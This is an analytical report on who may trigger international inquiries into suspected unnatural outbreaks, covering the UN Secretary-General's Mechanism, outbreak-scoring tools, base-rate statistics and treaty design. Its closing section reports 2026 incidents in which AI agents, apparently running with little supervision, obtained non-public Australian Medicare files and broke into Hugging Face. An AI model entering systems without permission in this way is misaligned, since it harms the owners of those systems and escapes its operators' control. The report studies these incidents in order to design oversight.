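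The plan for accidents is the least developed, although suspected accidents are a large part of the reason for having the mechanism. If the mechanism found that a pathogen had escaped from a laboratory, the Secretary-General would make a "contextual decision", which might be to publish the finding, press the government to improve safety, or keep the matter quiet. No other body has a general mandate to take over such a case, in the way that WHO can take over a natural outbreak.

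Leaving this open could help investigators gain access, because a government that had suffered an accident would not face a fixed penalty for admitting it. But the government also would not know whether the finding would become public, and might refuse access for that reason. Annex 13 eases the same fear by ruling out blame, but NTI's proposed mandate, to "establish the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak", does not rule it out.

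### Overlap, access and dependence on one office

NTI says the mechanism would not duplicate WHO's work, because WHO would continue the public health investigation and supply data to the mechanism, which would link existing bodies. WHO could then leave the political questions to the Secretary-General. This would suit WHO as long as governments saw its work as separate from the mechanism's. If an inquiry from WHO could trigger an assessment, a host government might see WHO's epidemiologists as the first stage of a security investigation and tell them less.

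The mechanism would also have no right of entry. NTI says that the affected country's cooperation would be critical and that governments still need to develop incentives or norms to encourage it. It proposes collecting data remotely where a visit is difficult, which would partly address the problem. In Southland, the staff might identify a laboratory from its publications and see from satellite images that it had closed suddenly. But they could not learn which strains it held or whether its workers had fallen ill. Remote data could justify asking for access but would rarely establish the event's origin on their own.

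Finally, the mechanism would depend on the Secretary-General's office. NTI considers this an advantage, because the Secretary-General could act without a vote that rival governments might block. He could also create the mechanism on his own authority, provided it had broad support from member states. NTI thinks the alternative, a General Assembly vote, is less feasible in the current political climate. But an Assembly resolution would give the mechanism a firmer basis, because a successor could close a body that rested only on the Secretary-General's authority, or leave it unused.

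It is also uncertain how much a faster answer would help during an outbreak. Korol argues in *Identifying Outbreak Origins* that researchers need to know the origin to develop vaccines and treatments quickly. But companies designed effective COVID-19 vaccines from the virus's genome while its origin was unknown. The stronger argument for speed is that investigators could prevent a second release from the same laboratory or attacker and collect evidence before it disappeared.

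In 2026 the mechanism was still a proposal. Its advocates include Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, who argued for it with two colleagues in an article that NTI summarised. NTI had discussed it with diplomats in Geneva, Berlin and New York, but described building a coalition of member states as a key open question. Secretary-General António Guterres had not created the mechanism, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so NTI will have to persuade his successor.

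### Kazakhstan's biological security agency

Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) proposes a permanent organisation under the BWC, the International Agency for Biological Security, with a conference of all its members, an elected Executive Council and a technical staff. The agency would be the main framework for verifying compliance with the BWC, and it could help with investigations started by the Security Council or the Secretary-General.

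The draft statute leaves the agency's own verification activities to a future annex, which BWC members would have to adopt. Until then, the staff could only plan and prepare. The Executive Council could consider a suspected violation and bring it to the conference, but the conference should decide substantive matters by consensus where possible.

One member could request a special session of the conference, but the request would need the support of a third of the members present and voting. This is harder than calling a formal consultative meeting, which any BWC member can already do alone. The agency could still be useful without a trigger of its own, because its permanent staff could support an investigation ordered by another body. But the statute as drafted would not add a new way to start an inquiry into an outbreak like the one in Southland, where no government was ready to allege a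 violation.

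## Whether outbreak data could start an inquiry by themselves

If outbreak data could start an inquiry by themselves, Northland would not have to accuse Southland or win a vote. Governments already accept a milder trigger of this kind, since the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations can oblige a state to notify WHO. A false alarm there leads to an unnecessary notification, but one that triggered an investigation could send foreign inspectors to a laboratory that had done nothing wrong. It therefore matters what the trigger would measure and how often it would be wrong.

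A test for unnatural outbreaks, meaning those caused by accidents or attacks, can miss an unnatural outbreak or flag a natural one. Its sensitivity is the share of unnatural outbreaks it flags, and its specificity is the share of natural outbreaks it does not flag. A test that flagged every outbreak would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

### The Grunow-Finke assessment tool

The most widely used test is a scoring system that Grunow and Finke published in 2002. They first applied it to a 1999–2000 outbreak in Kosovo of tularaemia, a bacterial disease carried by rodents and hares, and judged the outbreak natural. Germany also presented the method to the United Nations in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*.

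Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools*, list its thirteen criteria. Eleven of them are clues, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | Clues |
|---|---|
| Setting | Biological risk; biological threat |
| Agent | Special features of the agent; high concentration in the environment |
| Spread | Intensity; way of transmission; timing; speed; geographic distribution; limitation to a particular population |
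| Patients | Unusual symptoms |

Assessors score each of the eleven clues from 0 to 3 and multiply the score by a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The highest possible total is 54, so the weights add up to 18.

| Total | Likelihood of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0–17 | Unlikely |
| 18–35 | Doubtful |
| 36–50 | Likely |
| 51–54 | Highly likely |

If assessors gave Southland's plague 2 points on every clue, the total would be 36 and an attack would be rated "likely", but taking one point off any clue would change the rating to "doubtful".

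The other two criteria are conclusive and are not included in the sum: identification of the agent as a biological warfare agent, and proof that somebody released it as a weapon. Such proof would normally come from an investigation, so a rule for starting one would have to rely on the eleven clues.

Some of the clues have little to do with disease. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* lists a political, military and social analysis of the crisis zone among the tool's inputs. A country with armed enemies or a suspect laboratory could therefore score points before anybody fell ill, and governments would disagree about how many it should get.

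### Results on past outbreaks

By the time of the 2017 review, researchers had applied the tool to 13 outbreaks. They correctly classified all five natural outbreaks but only three of the eight unnatural ones, which gives a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of 38 percent. One of the unnatural outbreaks was the *Salmonella* attack by the Rajneesh sect in Oregon in 1984. Health officials first took it for ordinary food poisoning and learned that it was deliberate only from a confession a year later.

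Chen and colleagues think high specificity is of little practical use, because health authorities already assume that outbreaks are natural. That is fair for a doctor who wants a reason to look more closely, but specificity matters a great deal for an automatic trigger, because it determines how many countries would face a needless inquiry.

The same researchers then tried to raise the tool's sensitivity in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance* (Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre, 2019), using 11 past outbreaks, eight unnatural and three natural. They removed some criteria, changed weights, added a criterion called "special insights" and set a new threshold. After testing 238 models, they found one that classified all 11 outbreaks correctly, so sensitivity rose to 100 percent and specificity stayed at 100 percent. It also correctly classified two further outbreaks,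 one unnatural and one natural.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. With 238 attempts and only 11 outbreaks, at least one model was likely to fit all 11, even if it would fail on new ones. Three natural outbreaks are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A tool that wrongly flagged a third of natural outbreaks would still classify all three correctly about 30 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool wrongly flags at most 5 percent of natural outbreaks, researchers would need to test it on 59 of them without a false alarm.

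Later tests have the same difficulty. Zhang, MacIntyre and colleagues (2024), in *Application of the Modified Grunow-Finke Risk Assessment Tool*, gave the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak 47 out of 60 points on the modified scale, where a score above 30 indicates an unnatural origin. But Sverdlovsk was among the eight unnatural outbreaks in the 2017 review, so it was probably also among the eight used for the recalibration. The assessors also used data published up to 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, whereas a trigger would have had to work with what outsiders knew in the first weeks.

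In *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise found a high probability that the pandemic had an unnatural origin. They consider this result consistent with a live vaccine whose virus had not been weakened enough, but they do not consider it definitive.

The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a 78 percent likelihood, but the figure is just 47 divided by 60. Nobody has shown that 78 in 100 outbreaks with that score are unnatural, and there are too few known cases to test this.

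### How much depends on the assessor

In 2024 a team from the University of New South Wales applied the modified tool to COVID-19 and gave it 41 points out of 60, above the threshold for an unnatural origin. The team's two assessors agreed completely. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, told BBC Science Focus (*COVID-19 more likely originated from a lab than animals*) that each score is subjective, and that people would probably get whichever result matched their existing belief about a laboratory leak.

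Raina MacIntyre, one of the researchers, replied that the scores might move in either direction but that both origins would probably still look plausible. That is a reasonable defence of using the tool to organise evidence, but not of using it to trigger an inquiry, because a trigger needs different assessors to end up on the same side of the threshold. WHO's advisory group judged in June 2025 that spread from animals was the "best supported" hypothesis, according to the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025).

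The result of another scoring system depends heavily on a few judgements. In *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019*, Radosavljevic (2021) checked 33 yes-or-no indicators and gave 17 points to an accident and 12 to a natural outbreak of a new disease. Three points of that five-point difference come from indicators about the location, number and distribution of people in Wuhan. He reasoned that a natural outbreak would more likely start in the countryside, near bats. Someone who thought a crowded city suited a natural outbreak just as well would score it 17 to 15.

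One of those three points is doubtful even by his own reasoning, because he writes that a densely populated city does not favour an accidental outbreak but gives the accident a point for it in his table. Without that point, the accident scores 16, and its rating drops from "highly probable" to "possible" under the cut-offs that Chen and colleagues list for this system.

The modified Grunow-Finke tool, as BBC Science Focus describes it, gives a score of 0 when no data is available, so a government that destroys hospital records, as the KGB reportedly did at Sverdlovsk, would lower its own score. A treaty could instead add points when a host state ignores a request for data, but then poor countries with few laboratories would look guilty.

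### What a genome can and cannot show

Genetic evidence seems more objective than a score. Analysts can compare a pathogen's genome with those of its known relatives and look for changes that evolution would be unlikely to produce. A clear sign of engineering would be a good reason to ask questions.

The absence of signs of engineering is much less informative than their presence, because an attacker or a careless laboratory can release an unaltered organism. A trigger that required such signs would have missed the attack in Oregon and the influenza strain of 1977, which aroused suspicion because it had changed so little since the 1950s, as if it had been kept frozen.

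Experts who agree on a virus's genetic sequence can also disagree about what it means. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and is missing from its closest relatives. The New South Wales team gave the virus's unusual structure 3 points, the score for a "clear indication or proof" of an unnatural origin. Jeremy Rossman, a virologist at the University of Kent, told BBC Science Focus that the cleavage site was far from conclusive proof.

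Developers of AI systems that generate DNA sequences may be able to make some artificial sequences easier to recognise. *GenoTrace* (2026) describes a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model leaves in the sequences it writes. A second model trained on those sequences picked up the pattern, and the researchers could still detect it after the edits they tested. But the result applies only to models that divide DNA into the same units, and nobody has validated the sequences in a laboratory experiment. A watermark would show that a particular kind of model had probably written a sequence, but a sequence without one could come from nature, another model or a person working in a laboratory.

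### Why most alarms would be false

Even a test much better than any of these would mostly raise false alarms, because unnatural outbreaks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 200 unusual outbreaks a year and one of them is unnatural. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would have a 90 percent chance of flagging that one, but it would also flag about 10 natural outbreaks.

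| Outbreaks a year | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not natural | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Natural | 9.95 | 189.05 | 199 |
| Total | 10.85 | 189.15 | 200 |

The test raises about 11 alarms a year, of which about 10 are false. An outbreak that sets off the alarm therefore has about a one in 12 chance of being unnatural (0.9 ÷ 10.85, or 8.3 percent).

Better sensitivity would barely change this. Even at 100 percent sensitivity, one alarm in 11 would be real. Raising specificity to 99 percent would make almost one in three real, but specificity would have to exceed 99.5 percent for half to be real. No tool has been tested on enough outbreaks to establish a figure that high.

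The invented rate of one in 200 may even be too high. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) covers 1,099 outbreak investigations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 1988 and 1999. In 44 of them the agent had potential for bioterrorism. Investigators considered intentional use in six of the 1,099, or about one in 180, and the share confirmed as attacks could be smaller. But these were ordinary investigations, and the share could be higher among outbreaks that already looked strange.

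*Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* reviews studies in which experts checked alerts from automated systems that look for outbreaks on hospital wards. The studies generally found that more than three-quarters of the alerts were real. According to the review, this share depends on how common outbreaks are, so the figure from hospitals, where they are common, doesn't show how the same methods would perform on rare attacks.

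Somebody also has to notice an outbreak before anyone can test its origin. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* pooled studies of systems that search for signs of disease and estimated the systems' sensitivity at 64 percent, with wide variation between studies. If that figure held for unnatural outbreaks, detection followed by a test of origin with 90 percent sensitivity would identify only about 58 percent of them.

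### How likely must an unnatural origin be?

A one-in-12 chance may still justify an inquiry, depending on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let F be the loss from a needless inquiry, including damage to the host state's trade and reputation. Let M be the loss from missing an unnatural outbreak that an inquiry would have uncovered, including harm from any second release that the inquiry would have prevented. Let p be the probability that the outbreak is unnatural.

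If investigators go, there is a probability of 1 − p that the inquiry was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If they stay at home, the expected cost is p × M. Going is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the inquiry should start when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

The threshold differs between kinds of inquiry because F differs. In a desk review, analysts study genomes, case reports and satellite images without travelling or asking the host for access. A field mission costs far more and puts the host under public suspicion. Suppose that F is 1 unit for a needless desk review and 20 for a needless field mission. These figures are also invented. The table uses the same M for both, which makes the desk review look slightly better than it is, because a review alone may not prevent the whole loss.

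| Cost of a missed event (M) | Threshold for a desk review | Threshold for a field mission | What an alarm at 8.3 percent justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 66.7% | Neither |
| 50 | 2.0% | 28.6% | Desk review only |
| 500 | 0.2% | 3.8% | Both |

In the middle row, a treaty could make the desk review automatic but hold back the mission. If the review was as accurate as the original test and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 0.81 of the 0.9 true alarms and only about 0.5 of the 10 false ones. A confirmed alarm would then have about a 62 percent chance of being true, well above the 28.6 percent needed for a mission. But if the analysts used the same data, they would repeat the same mistakes, so the review would need new evidence, such as genomes from additional patients.

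For a contagious disease that is still spreading, M could be very large. In the last row, even the starting probability of one in 200 exceeds the threshold for a desk review, so analysts should do a desk review of every unusual outbreak without waiting for an alarm. With the same invented costs, sending a field mission straight after an alarm is worthwhile only if missing an event costs at least 11 times as much as a needless mission.

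Delay also raises the threshold for a field mission, because a mission can prevent less of the loss once samples have decayed. If M falls from 50 to 25 while governments argue, the threshold rises from 28.6 to 44.4 percent. A state that has stalled for months can then correctly say that the evidence no longer justifies a visit.

The formula also obscures a conflict of interest. Southland would bear most of the harm from a needless mission (F), while its neighbours would bear much of the harm from a missed release (M). If Southland puts M at 10 and Northland puts it at 500, they can agree that the probability is 8.3 percent and still disagree about whether to send a mission. They would find it easier to agree on a threshold in a treaty, before either knew which of them would be the host.

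## Automatic triggers weighed against political discretion

Even if Northland and Southland agreed on a threshold, they would still have to agree on who applies it. They could make the trigger automatic, or let an official or a council decide each time whether an inquiry would be wise. The arguments on both sides depend on how governments behave under each rule, and there is some evidence of this behavior.

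### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger's most obvious advantage is speed, since samples decay while governments debate. But much of the delay can come before anyone makes a request, as in Cuba's case, or after an inquiry has formally begun, as in Syria in 2013. The argument is stronger for COVID-19, where an automatic trigger could have removed most of the 110 days between WHO's declaration of an emergency and the World Health Assembly's request for work on the virus's origin, but not the later wait for access to Wuhan.

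A single official can also act quickly. Think Global Health's *Reforming WHO* describes how, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency without first convening the emergency committee. An automatic trigger matters most when the official is reluctant to act or must first persuade a council.

Automatic triggers also treat powerful and weak states alike, whereas any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a Council inquiry. The usual objection is that powerful states will stay out of any treaty that binds them this way. The United States ended the negotiations on the BWC protocol, and China, Russia and the United States are among the states keeping the test-ban treaty out of force. However, all five permanent members have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of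 them can veto a challenge inspection. Powerful states will therefore sometimes accept such a rule, though perhaps only for weapons they have already decided to give up.

Supporters also expect less stigma, because starting an inquiry by rule doesn't imply an accusation. This holds for air accidents, where investigators look into every serious crash. But if a team were sent only once a decade under an automatic trigger for disease, the host would look like a suspect because such visits were rare. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts discussed how to make challenge inspections seem less extraordinary. They thought one or two a year would be good for the treaty, and wondered whether a government should request one just to test the procedure, which no government is known to have done since.

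### The case for discretion

Governments sometimes ask for inquiries in bad faith. Western diplomats told The Century Foundation that they saw the Russian-Iranian plan for inspecting Syria's Shayrat air base as an attempt to confuse matters and derail existing investigations or, if the plan was voted down, to discredit later inspections. Discretion allowed members to reject that plan, as it allowed the Security Council to reject Russia's proposed commission in November 2022.

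But if the diplomats were right, the accuser also stood to gain from the rejection. An inspection that finds nothing may counter a false charge better than a vote against investigating. Political discretion can also block well-founded requests. A Security Council vote, for example, might have blocked the inquiries into Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s.

An accuser may also want access to a site to gather intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the requesting state send an observer with the inspectors. In a British mock inspection that Tucker describes, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of concealment. An automatic trigger therefore needs rules on what the accuser may see during a visit.

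Discretion also leaves room for diplomacy. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought many countries would take a challenge inspection request as a "slap in the face" if private talks hadn't come first. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives an example of patience working. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations due from the convention's members were still missing. The OPCW avoided calling this non-compliance and helped governments with the paperwork and legislation. Their performance improved over the following years.

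Trapp does not extend this approach to the making or use of chemical weapons, which he thinks requires a swift response. Private talks can also alert a violator, who may then remove the evidence. A treaty can reduce that danger by letting talks and the inquiry proceed at the same time. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a government can consult the accused state without giving up its right to request an inspection at any time.

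Defenders of discretion also argue that an inquiry has little point if the host will obstruct it. The "yellow rain" investigators reached no conclusion, and UNSCOM needed more than four years in Iraq despite its exceptional powers. But investigators can sometimes succeed without the host's help. In 2020 an OPCW team that Syria's government had refused to deal with found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Succeeding this way would be harder after an outbreak, because identifying the pathogen would not show that anybody had released it.

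### Hiding the data that would start an inquiry

If outbreak data can start an inquiry, a government can try to avoid one by not collecting or reporting the data. It may have reason to do this even when it expects no inquiry. The international health rules rest on a bargain in which states report disease early and others, in return, limit measures that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to the sanitary conferences of the nineteenth century.

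Governments often break the second half of the bargain, which is to refrain from imposing trade and travel barriers. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed them against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*, argues that governments used the barriers as political cover to avoid losing support at home. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, points out that a country that discovers an outbreak knows that others cannot credibly promise restraint.

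*Concealing Disease* analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports. The unwillingness can start at the local level. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a field epidemiologist recalls a tourist town that did not want to officially declare a cholera outbreak.

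Meningitis in Africa provides some of the best evidence that penalties and rewards change what governments report. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to WHO from 54 countries before and after two policy changes. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims. In 1996, a new international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics.

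The researchers measured year-to-year changes in whether each country reported any cases from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi requirement, an additional 5.0 percent of countries stopped reporting each year compared with the earlier trend. Once countries received vaccine for reporting, the trend reversed, with 6.2 percent more countries reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no comparable change.

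The fall after 1988 was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. A country in the belt could not have credibly claimed to have no cases. This is a problem for a trigger based on outbreak data, because an outbreak of a disease unexpected in that place can point to a deliberate release. If the same pattern holds, governments would find those outbreaks the easiest to hide.

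Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. WHO introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis along with the vaccine scheme, and this change in reporting may explain part of the later rise.

A government has less to gain from hiding an outbreak if someone else can announce it. Until the revised International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, WHO could not alert its members to an outbreak without the affected country's consent. In *Empowered by Information*, Ge (2025) compared the number of Disease Outbreak News reports, WHO's public notices, on countries politically close to the United States and those distant from it, before and after the change. Reports increased for countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for those distant from China or Russia.

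Ge explains this with a formal model in which a well-connected country has good reason to report an outbreak anyway, because its partners would rather send help than impose a ban that hurts their own economies. An isolated country expects bans and little help, so it hides the outbreak unless it thinks WHO will publish the news regardless. The result comes from a working paper and depends on a count of WHO's own notices, so part of the increase could come from WHO publishing more, even if governments were not reporting more to it.

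### The travel bans after Omicron

Governments also notice how others fare after reporting an outbreak. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* records that countries which failed to notify WHO under its older rules cited the losses of countries that had complied. A prominent later example is South Africa, which in November 2021 published information about a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron, a few days after detecting it, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*.

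Britain was the first to ban flights from the region, and other countries followed. DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry, called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). WHO officials warned that such bans could deter countries from reporting future variants (The Washington Times, 2021). According to the article *Omicron*, the variant was already the dominant strain in Britain when the country lifted its ban on 15 December. The ban may have slightly delayed Omicron's spread in Britain, but it did not keep the variant out.

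*Data sharing* contrasts this with SARS, when China withheld data in 2002 and other countries did not impose travel bans. The comparison makes concealment look more beneficial than it was. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests during the SARS outbreak. WHO's travel advice was probably one of the reasons. South Africa's record also weakens the argument that bans deter governments from reporting, because it reported Omicron promptly even though it had already faced flight bans after announcing an earlier variant, Beta.

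South Africa lost trade after reporting an outbreak, although nobody had accused it of anything, so making inquiries neutral would not stop countries from being penalized for reporting. An automatic trigger could add the burden of an inquiry to that penalty, and its effect on reporting would depend on whose information could set off the trigger.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Southland will lose 10 units of trade once other countries know it has plague, and that reporting the outbreak brings aid worth 3. If Southland hides the outbreak, there is an 80 percent chance that others find out, in which case it gets no aid and loses a further 3 in reputation. It would lose another 5 if there were an inquiry.

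| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper for Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic inquiry | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 | Reporting |
| Only Southland's own report starts an inquiry | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 | Hiding |
| Confirmed data from any source start an inquiry | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 | Reporting |

A trigger should therefore accept data from foreign hospitals, journalists and laboratories as well as from the host government. Even then, Southland reports only if the chance of discovery is above 67 percent (12 ÷ 18), compared with 54 percent (7 ÷ 13) without an automatic inquiry. Raising the aid that follows a report to 6 could offset this, because the loss from reporting would fall to 9 and the required chance of discovery to 50 percent.

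Discovery is least likely in closed societies. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* links shorter reporting delays to internet access and a free press. Confirmation is another obstacle. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO generally needs the national authorities' consent to verify an outbreak. If the treaty required WHO's verification, the host could delay the trigger by withholding consent, so laboratories outside the host's control would have to confirm the outbreak.

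### Rights that governments do not use

A trigger that relies on requests depends less on the host's data, because the requesting state can use its own evidence. But governments may not make requests. Challenge inspection has gone unused since 1997, even though a request does not need a vote to approve it.

Governments may fear retaliation through the same procedure. When Tucker's workshop met in 2002, Cuba was accusing the United States of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Guantanamo Bay naval base. If the United States had demanded an inspection in Iran, which it suspected of violations, it could have expected a demand for one at an American base. Smaller states may worry more about trade, as Australia had reason to after it called for an inquiry into COVID-19.

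Governments may also fear exposing their intelligence. Tucker's participants expected that anything a government told the OPCW's Executive Council would probably leak, so they advised relying on press reports and other public evidence as far as possible. But inspectors need fairly precise information, because an inspection lasts only 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Giving them only vague information to protect a source makes a negative finding more likely.

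A negative finding could hurt the accuser and the treaty. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" and would more likely find a pattern of discrepancies. He also warned that a poorly executed first inspection could undermine the convention's credibility. That makes each government more willing to leave the first request to another. The risk would be greater for biological weapons, because a small laboratory can quickly destroy its cultures and claim an innocent use for its equipment.

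If certain facts automatically trigger an investigation, no government has to risk retaliation or reveal a source by requesting one. But an automatic trigger also gives the host state more reason to hide those facts. A treaty could allow both automatic triggers and government requests, so that a state that suppressed its outbreak data could still face a request based on other evidence. It could also let the head of the inspection body start an investigation, which the OPCW's Director-General cannot do.

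### Starting an inquiry without access

When an inquiry starts automatically, investigators still need access to the country. The table sorts existing procedures by how they start and how investigators get that access.

| | Host agrees case by case | Host has consented in advance | Others compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody decides to start | WHO missions; Secretary-General's Mechanism | On-site inspection under the test-ban treaty, once in force | UN inspections in Iraq after 1991 |
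| Automatic or nearly so | BWC formal consultative meeting, if it proposes a visit | Challenge inspection | None |

The last cell is empty because only a Security Council decision can compel access. A treaty could refer every refusal to the Council automatically, but it could not oblige the Council to act.

An investigation can be worth starting even without access to the site. Investigators can ask neighbouring countries to preserve samples from travellers, and they can interview witnesses abroad. But an inquiry that cannot reach the site may leave an innocent host country under suspicion for years, as the "yellow rain" inquiries did. The rules should therefore let investigators close a case as undetermined and reopen it if the host later grants access.

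### Mixed designs

Treaty drafters can make one stage of an investigation automatic and leave another to political discretion. The simplest way is to have a desk review start automatically but require a decision before a field mission. Governments then could not delay the first collection of evidence, and publishing the review would put pressure on whoever decides on the mission.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a weaker mechanism. Trapp notes that its Executive Council may be asked to set up a group of experts to examine all available information about a concern, but the group does not start work automatically.

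However, a desk review depends on records that the host controls. A government could keep the review inconclusive by withholding them, and its allies could then cite the result as a reason not to send investigators. A treaty could prevent this by treating missing data as grounds for a mission. To avoid penalising poor countries, it could exempt hosts that lack laboratories but accept outside help to collect the data.

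Under red-light voting, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, so governments that prefer to abstain can't block it. Inspections are especially hard to stop under the Chemical Weapons Convention because the accuser and the accused cannot vote but still count as members. If both sit on the 41-member council, opponents need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, or almost 80 percent. Tucker also reports that many delegates were based in Brussels, so they might struggle to reach The Hague and get instructions within the 12 hours allowed for stopping an inspection. But red-light voting doesn't help a government that is afraid to request an inspection, and it lets weak accusations through along with strong ones.

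Independent reviewers could reject weak accusations without considering whether an inquiry is politically convenient. For example, a panel of scientists could have 72 hours to check a request against a written standard, and the request would go forward if the panel missed the deadline. Council members would then not each have to apply their own standard of proof, as they did in November 2022.

The panel could judge only whether the reported facts were credible and lacked an adequate explanation, not whether the outbreak was natural. Trapp says that technical fact-finding needs accepted methods with known margins of error, and nobody has such a method for separating natural from unnatural outbreaks. Governments would also argue over the panel's membership, and some would still refuse to show it secret evidence.

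If the host has consented in advance, investigators do not have to negotiate each visit from scratch, as they had to in Syria and China. The main objection is that inspectors might see military or commercial secrets. Tucker reports that Britain held trial inspections at its own government sites and concluded that a well-prepared host could offer some access to any building, however sensitive. These were friendly exercises planned with chemical inspections in mind, so they do not fully answer the objection for biological laboratories.

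A host government that has consented in advance can still use the permitted delays to remove evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host monitors the site's exits itself until the inspectors arrive. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility". A government can also break its promise or decline to join the treaty.

Requiring a host to give reasons for refusing a mission would help when the host neither accepts nor rejects one. The treaty would need a deadline after which silence counts as refusal, and the reasons would have to be public. But a host could still cite a danger to the team that outsiders could not check. A host would find it harder to avoid scrutiny this way if it also had to offer an alternative, such as duplicate samples or interviews with patients in another country. A refusal would still not prove guilt, because an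 innocent government may want to protect unrelated secrets.

Penalties for abusive requests would discourage governments from using investigations to harass rivals. If the penalty is a share of the inspection's cost, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a rich government could easily pay it, but a poor one might not risk making a request even if its suspicion is honest. Suspending the right to make requests, as the 2001 draft BWC protocol would have allowed, affects rich and poor governments more evenly.

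Either penalty could make governments even more reluctant to request an inquiry. A treaty should therefore punish only states that knew their allegations were false, and specify that a negative finding is not evidence of abuse. Proving what a government knew would be difficult, so the penalty would mainly deter governments from fabricating evidence that others could check.

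## Applying these rules to AI incidents that cross borders

In 2026 governments also had to ask who may start an inquiry when an AI system causes an incident in another country. AI companies were running agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some agents got into foreign computer systems without permission. No treaty gives anyone the right to open an international inquiry into such an incident, and the inquiries of 2026 began because a company or a victim chose to disclose what had happened.

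### What started the inquiries of 2026

The best documented case involves OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Australia), one of its AI agents was researching medical spending when it obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

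| Date in Australia, 2026 | Step | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
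| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tip-offs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore had no reason to ask for an inquiry during the first 83 days.

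OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because of another incident. In July, nearly 700 agents built with its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The company then reviewed its past training and test runs and found the Australian breaches in August (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

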